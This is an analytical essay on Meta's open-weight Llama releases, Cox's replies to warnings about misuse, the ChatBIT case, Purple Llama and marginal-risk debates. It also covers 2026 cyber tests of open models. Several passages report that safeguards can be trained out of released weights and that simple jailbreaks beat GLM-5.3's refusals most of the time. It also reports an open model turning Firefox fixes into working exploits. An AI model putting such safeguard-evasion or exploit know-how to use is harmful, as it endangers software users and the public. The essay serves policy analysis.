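Meta can't fix a fault in Llama for everyone at once, the way LM Arena could correct its ranking. In its NTIA submission, Meta conceded that safety problems can be harder to fix in open models because the developer "can't issue patches" as it would for ordinary software. It argued that outside scrutiny makes up for this, partly because criminals who find a weakness in a closed model are unlikely to report it.

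One of Meta's own examples shows the limits of that argument. Researchers found ways to trick BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot, into remembering false information, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. But anyone who kept running BlenderBot 2 still had the old weakness. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for every customer by replacing the model on its own servers.

A Linux user can usually install a small correction and keep the rest of the system as it was, although many people don't update their software, so old faults survive there too. A company that has fine-tuned Llama has to download a new model, then repeat its fine-tuning and testing. The makers of each derivative model would have to decide whether that was worth the trouble.

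## How did Cox answer warnings about misuse and about weights that cannot be recalled?

Critics worried that some people would want a copy of Llama precisely because Meta could no longer change it. Cox gave his fullest public answer in May 2024, when a journalist asked him about China. He cited Llama's license and the many people who benefit from openness, but granted that critics had a case about the most capable models. He did not discuss the difficulty of recalling released weights, then or in any other statement found so far.

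### The warnings

On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of a subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Zuckerberg asking him to account for the leak of the first Llama. They feared that people would use it for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. In one of their examples, a user asked for a note that pretended to be from someone's son who needed money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused the request, but Llama wrote the note.

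That comparison was a little unfair because the first Llama was a raw research model, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to turn down such requests. Meta gave the chat versions of Llama 2 similar training a month later.

The senators' main argument didn't depend on the example. They acknowledged that criminals had misused ChatGPT, but argued that OpenAI could respond by changing it, while released models "will always be available to bad actors." They saw no sign that Meta had seriously assessed this risk, and asked whether it had any rules for deciding that a model was too capable to publish. They accepted that outsiders could find and fix faults in open models, and that openness could stop a few companies from dominating AI.

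Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more concerned about future systems. In remarks reprinted by Fortune (2023), he said OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to favor openness. He argued that publishing AI made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. In a talk posted online by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship program, he said the best reason for openness was to keep a small number of companies from controlling the technology. He thought there would be a stronger reason against openness once people could simply tell an AI to do dangerous biological work on its own. He also said that companies, certainly including OpenAI, had commercial incentives to stay closed.

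The case against releasing open weights hasn't become obvious to everyone. OpenAI itself published an open-weight model in 2025, after filtering hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data, according to Fortune (2025).

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to investigate widely available models. Nover's *Why Meta opened up* quotes the order's warning about "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards within the model."

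### Why nobody can recall a published model

A downloaded model runs without any connection to the company that made it. Meta could delete Llama from its website, but existing copies would keep working, and people could pass them on, as they did with the leaked first version.

Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that after release, a developer can no longer monitor every user, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness, or withdraw the model. Safeguards built into the model are included in the release, but people who have the weights can often train them out. Filtering the training data, as OpenAI did, is harder to undo because the model never learned the filtered material.

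The inability to recall weights matters mainly when the developer has misjudged the model, for example because users discover an ability that the company's tests missed. Meta can then publish a safer model, but the people it worries about most have no reason to switch to it.

### Cox's answer at Bloomberg Tech

The journalist at the Bloomberg Live event cited Chinese state media reports that start-ups in China widely used Llama. She asked how common this was and whether Meta needed guardrails against harmful use. Cox gave no estimate. He said the race between China and the West was "incredibly meaningful" and that Meta took part in discussions with advisers on AI and national security.

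He then turned to the license, which he said contained "legal terms which prevent misuse of Llama." He said Meta had set its guardrails after consulting experts on national security, cybersecurity and public health, and had "some legal recourse" over how people used the model. "Prevent" is too strong, because a license can forbid misuse and give Meta grounds to sue, but the model runs the same way for someone who ignores it. The consultation may have been more useful than the license, since advice given before a release can stop a mistake that can't be reversed afterward. But Cox didn't name the experts or describe their advice, so outsiders can't judge how much difference it made.

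Right after his remark about legal recourse, Cox conceded that there were arguments to consider, "especially as models get closer to the frontier" and as investment rises. He didn't spell them out. Since he was qualifying that remark, they were most likely arguments that a license is not enough for a very capable model. He may have mentioned investment because an expensive model gives a rival country something it would struggle to build itself.

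Clegg had relied on a similar distinction when Meta released Llama 2. He told Axios, in *Meta's double-headed Llama*, that nobody could "predict or litigate for all downstream uses," but that Llama 2 was not a frontier model. He said Meta's tests on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had turned up only "very marginal" problems. He had also written that some models should stay closed for safety. Both men were defending the release of models they considered fairly safe, which left open what Meta should do when it built a more dangerous one.

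Cox spent the rest of his answer on the benefits of openness. He pointed out that China had also had access to the free software on which Facebook was built, and said people should consider every region that gains from open source, not just the United States and China. He was making this argument when he proposed a historical study and said he was not "a complete zealot."

The point about China is reasonable for ordinary uses. Few people think Linux should have stayed secret because Chinese companies run it. But Linux is a poor guide to the risks of a model that can plan and carry out a cyberattack for someone who lacks the skill. The kind of repairs that make Linux safer also wouldn't stop a criminal from using Llama to write scam messages, because the criminal isn't exploiting a flaw that an update would remove.

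### The license and the Chinese military

The license was tested in November 2024, six months after the interview, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used a 13-billion-weight version of Llama to build a military tool called ChatBIT. According to details quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's leading research body, had described the tool in a paper that June. They designed it to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions.

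Meta's terms did not allow military use, but the researchers used the model anyway. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) reported that Meta's policy for Llama 2 also barred crime and warfare.

It is less clear how much they gained. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, noted that the model was far from cutting-edge and that ChatBIT might not be in use. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the army had "deployed" ChatBIT, but the Reuters passage it quoted shows only that researchers built it.

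Meta responded that one outdated American model was "irrelevant" when China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States and Chinese companies were releasing open models just as fast. Cox had defended Llama partly by citing its license, but in the statement Meyer quoted, Meta argued that breaking the license had made no difference.

That was the better argument, because the license could do little to stop misuse. To enforce it, Meta has to discover the misuse, identify the user and persuade a court with power over that user to act. The researchers in this case had published a paper, so the first two steps were easy. But an American company is unlikely to get a Chinese court to punish the army's scientists, and a judgment wouldn't erase their copies. A criminal who runs Llama privately would also be harder to find.

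The terms do matter to companies with a reputation and assets to protect. David Evan Harris, a former research manager at Meta, told Nover that "the threat of lawsuit is the enforcement." Nover thought this might deter Google or TikTok but probably not criminals or hostile states. On 4 November, a few days after the Reuters story about the Chinese researchers who had used Llama without permission, Meta announced that it was making the model available to the US military and to American defense contractors, which had needed its permission.

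### What Purple Llama could do

In December 2023, Meta also launched Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools for developers. Neither of Meta's two announcements of the project quotes Cox, but the tools support his claim that Meta was trying to be responsible.

One of the tools, CyberSec Eval, is a set of tests that measure how often a model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with cyberattacks, according to Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023). Meta's first results showed "meaningful cybersecurity risks" of both kinds. A developer can run the tests before choosing a model or launching a product.

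The other tool, Llama Guard, is a separate model that checks text going into and out of a chatbot. If a bank uses Llama to answer customers and one asks for help with a scam, Llama Guard can flag the question before it reaches Llama. If Llama gives a harmful answer, Llama Guard can flag that too, and the bank's software can withhold it. Meta said in *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* that it wanted developers to be able to adapt the tool to their needs.

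This helps the bank, which might otherwise have to build a filter itself. But a scammer who has downloaded Llama won't install Llama Guard. Meta can use CyberSec Eval to learn that a model is dangerous before publishing the weights, but neither tool lets Meta control what people do with them afterwards.

### The marginal-risk reply

The best reply to the critics is that they have to show how much harm a release adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this argument in a 2024 paper on the social effects of open models. They proposed measuring marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. If a scammer can already write convincing messages, another model that can write them adds little risk, even if nobody can withdraw it. In July 2024 the NTIA, the US agency that had received Meta's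 submission on open weights, recommended watching for evidence of danger rather than restricting open weights at that point.

Meta's response to the ChatBIT story was an argument of this kind, and even its critics partly agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation called the use of Llama "not particularly concerning" because a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2.5, already rivaled one of the larger Llama 3 models. But it worried that as American export controls on chips widened the gap, Meta would keep publishing stronger models and give China abilities it couldn't yet develop itself. Chinese companies went on to publish the best open models, so withholding Llama would not have kept capable open models out of reach in 2026. Llama may still have helped those companies, given the complaint inside Meta that DeepSeek had borrowed from Llama's architecture.

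Marginal risk also changes with each release. The first open model with a dangerous ability may add a lot of risk, and the second adds much less because the first is already available. By June 2026, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with Western security agencies that it was no longer possible to restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. On that view, one more open model of the same strength changes little. But if several developers each used this reasoning to publish a model slightly stronger than the last, the total increase in risk could be large.

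### Evidence from cyberattacks

Cybersecurity offers the best recent test. In May 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* cited DeepSeek-R1's results in tests of offensive skill and warned that open models would speed up malware development. A year later, AISI gave models 70 cyber tasks and let them attack simulated networks. One attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

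CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out, but well behind the strongest American closed models. Its safeguards were weak, and it refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

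Z.ai was at first more cautious with the next version, GLM-5.3. Axios reported in August that only selected security partners could use it (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), but the weights were public by the end of September. On 16 October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated for Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than the four-month average Epoch AI had found for general ability, but it doesn't show that the cyber gap has grown since AISI's study, because the two groups used different tests.

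A half-year lag helps defenders if they get the closed model first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what attackers could do, though it also helped defenders. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models, but the comparison is the right one for judging marginal risk.

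The code for the Firefox web browser is public, so anyone can see a security fix before it reaches users in an update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the group's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a website the attacker had prepared, though the attacker would still need to get people there before the update arrived.

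It is harder to establish whether all this has caused much more real harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his early-autumn argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He had reasoned that GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and hacks followed, which some people called "Black October." Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He expected an expensive period of repairs rather than a collapse.

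The disclosures alone don't show whether people found the flaws with open or closed models, and many came from defenders doing their job. Axios reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, but an agent built from open-source software can also run on a closed model. There is good evidence that open weights make serious attacks cheaper and harder to stop, but so far little evidence of how much damage they have added. Most of the evidence concerns Chinese models. None of these studies identifies Llama as a major source of the new risk, which suggests that Cox was defending a fairly safe set of releases.

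### Why Muse Spark stayed closed

In April 2026, Meta reached the situation Cox had alluded to. It released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's group, but kept the weights private. Kahn (2026) described the model as competitive with the leading models on many tasks, but not ahead across the board. Wang later told Bloomberg that it "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training," particularly in biology, according to Telecomlive. Other risks were also elevated. Wang said rival labs were running into the same problem. According to Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*, he thought Meta's old approach no longer suited its most advanced models.

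Meta's own tests support the part about biology. Meta wrote in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, and it rated this risk as high. It then added refusals, systems to detect persistent malicious use, and monitoring of users' behavior over time, and lowered the rating to "moderate or lower." Meta can monitor users because the model runs on its servers. Meta also said it had not tested malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed users had no access to the weights. The lower rating therefore doesn't apply to a downloadable version.

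The same report contains some evidence for the other side. Meta tested how well models could help with the hardest practical steps in making and using such weapons. Muse Spark scored 50 on the biological steps, while an unnamed open-weight model scored 56. The two tied on carrying out an attack, and Muse Spark led on the chemical steps, 67 to 53. By these measures, publishing Muse Spark would have added little to the biological risk that another company had already created. Meta evidently did not think that was enough reason to publish it in April, though it also had commercial reasons to keep the model closed.

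Wang's account closely fits Cox's concession that the arguments against openness carried more weight near the frontier, since Meta closed a model when it reached that point. Zuckerberg had moved the same way in between, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). But Cox never said publicly which test result would make a model too dangerous to release, so his concession gave Meta no rule to follow.

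In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after extra safety training. People with the weights may be able to undo that training, and Meta cannot monitor what they do. Meta may have decided that comparable open models had made the added risk small by then, but it cannot recall the weights if it was wrong. No public comment by Cox on either decision has been found.
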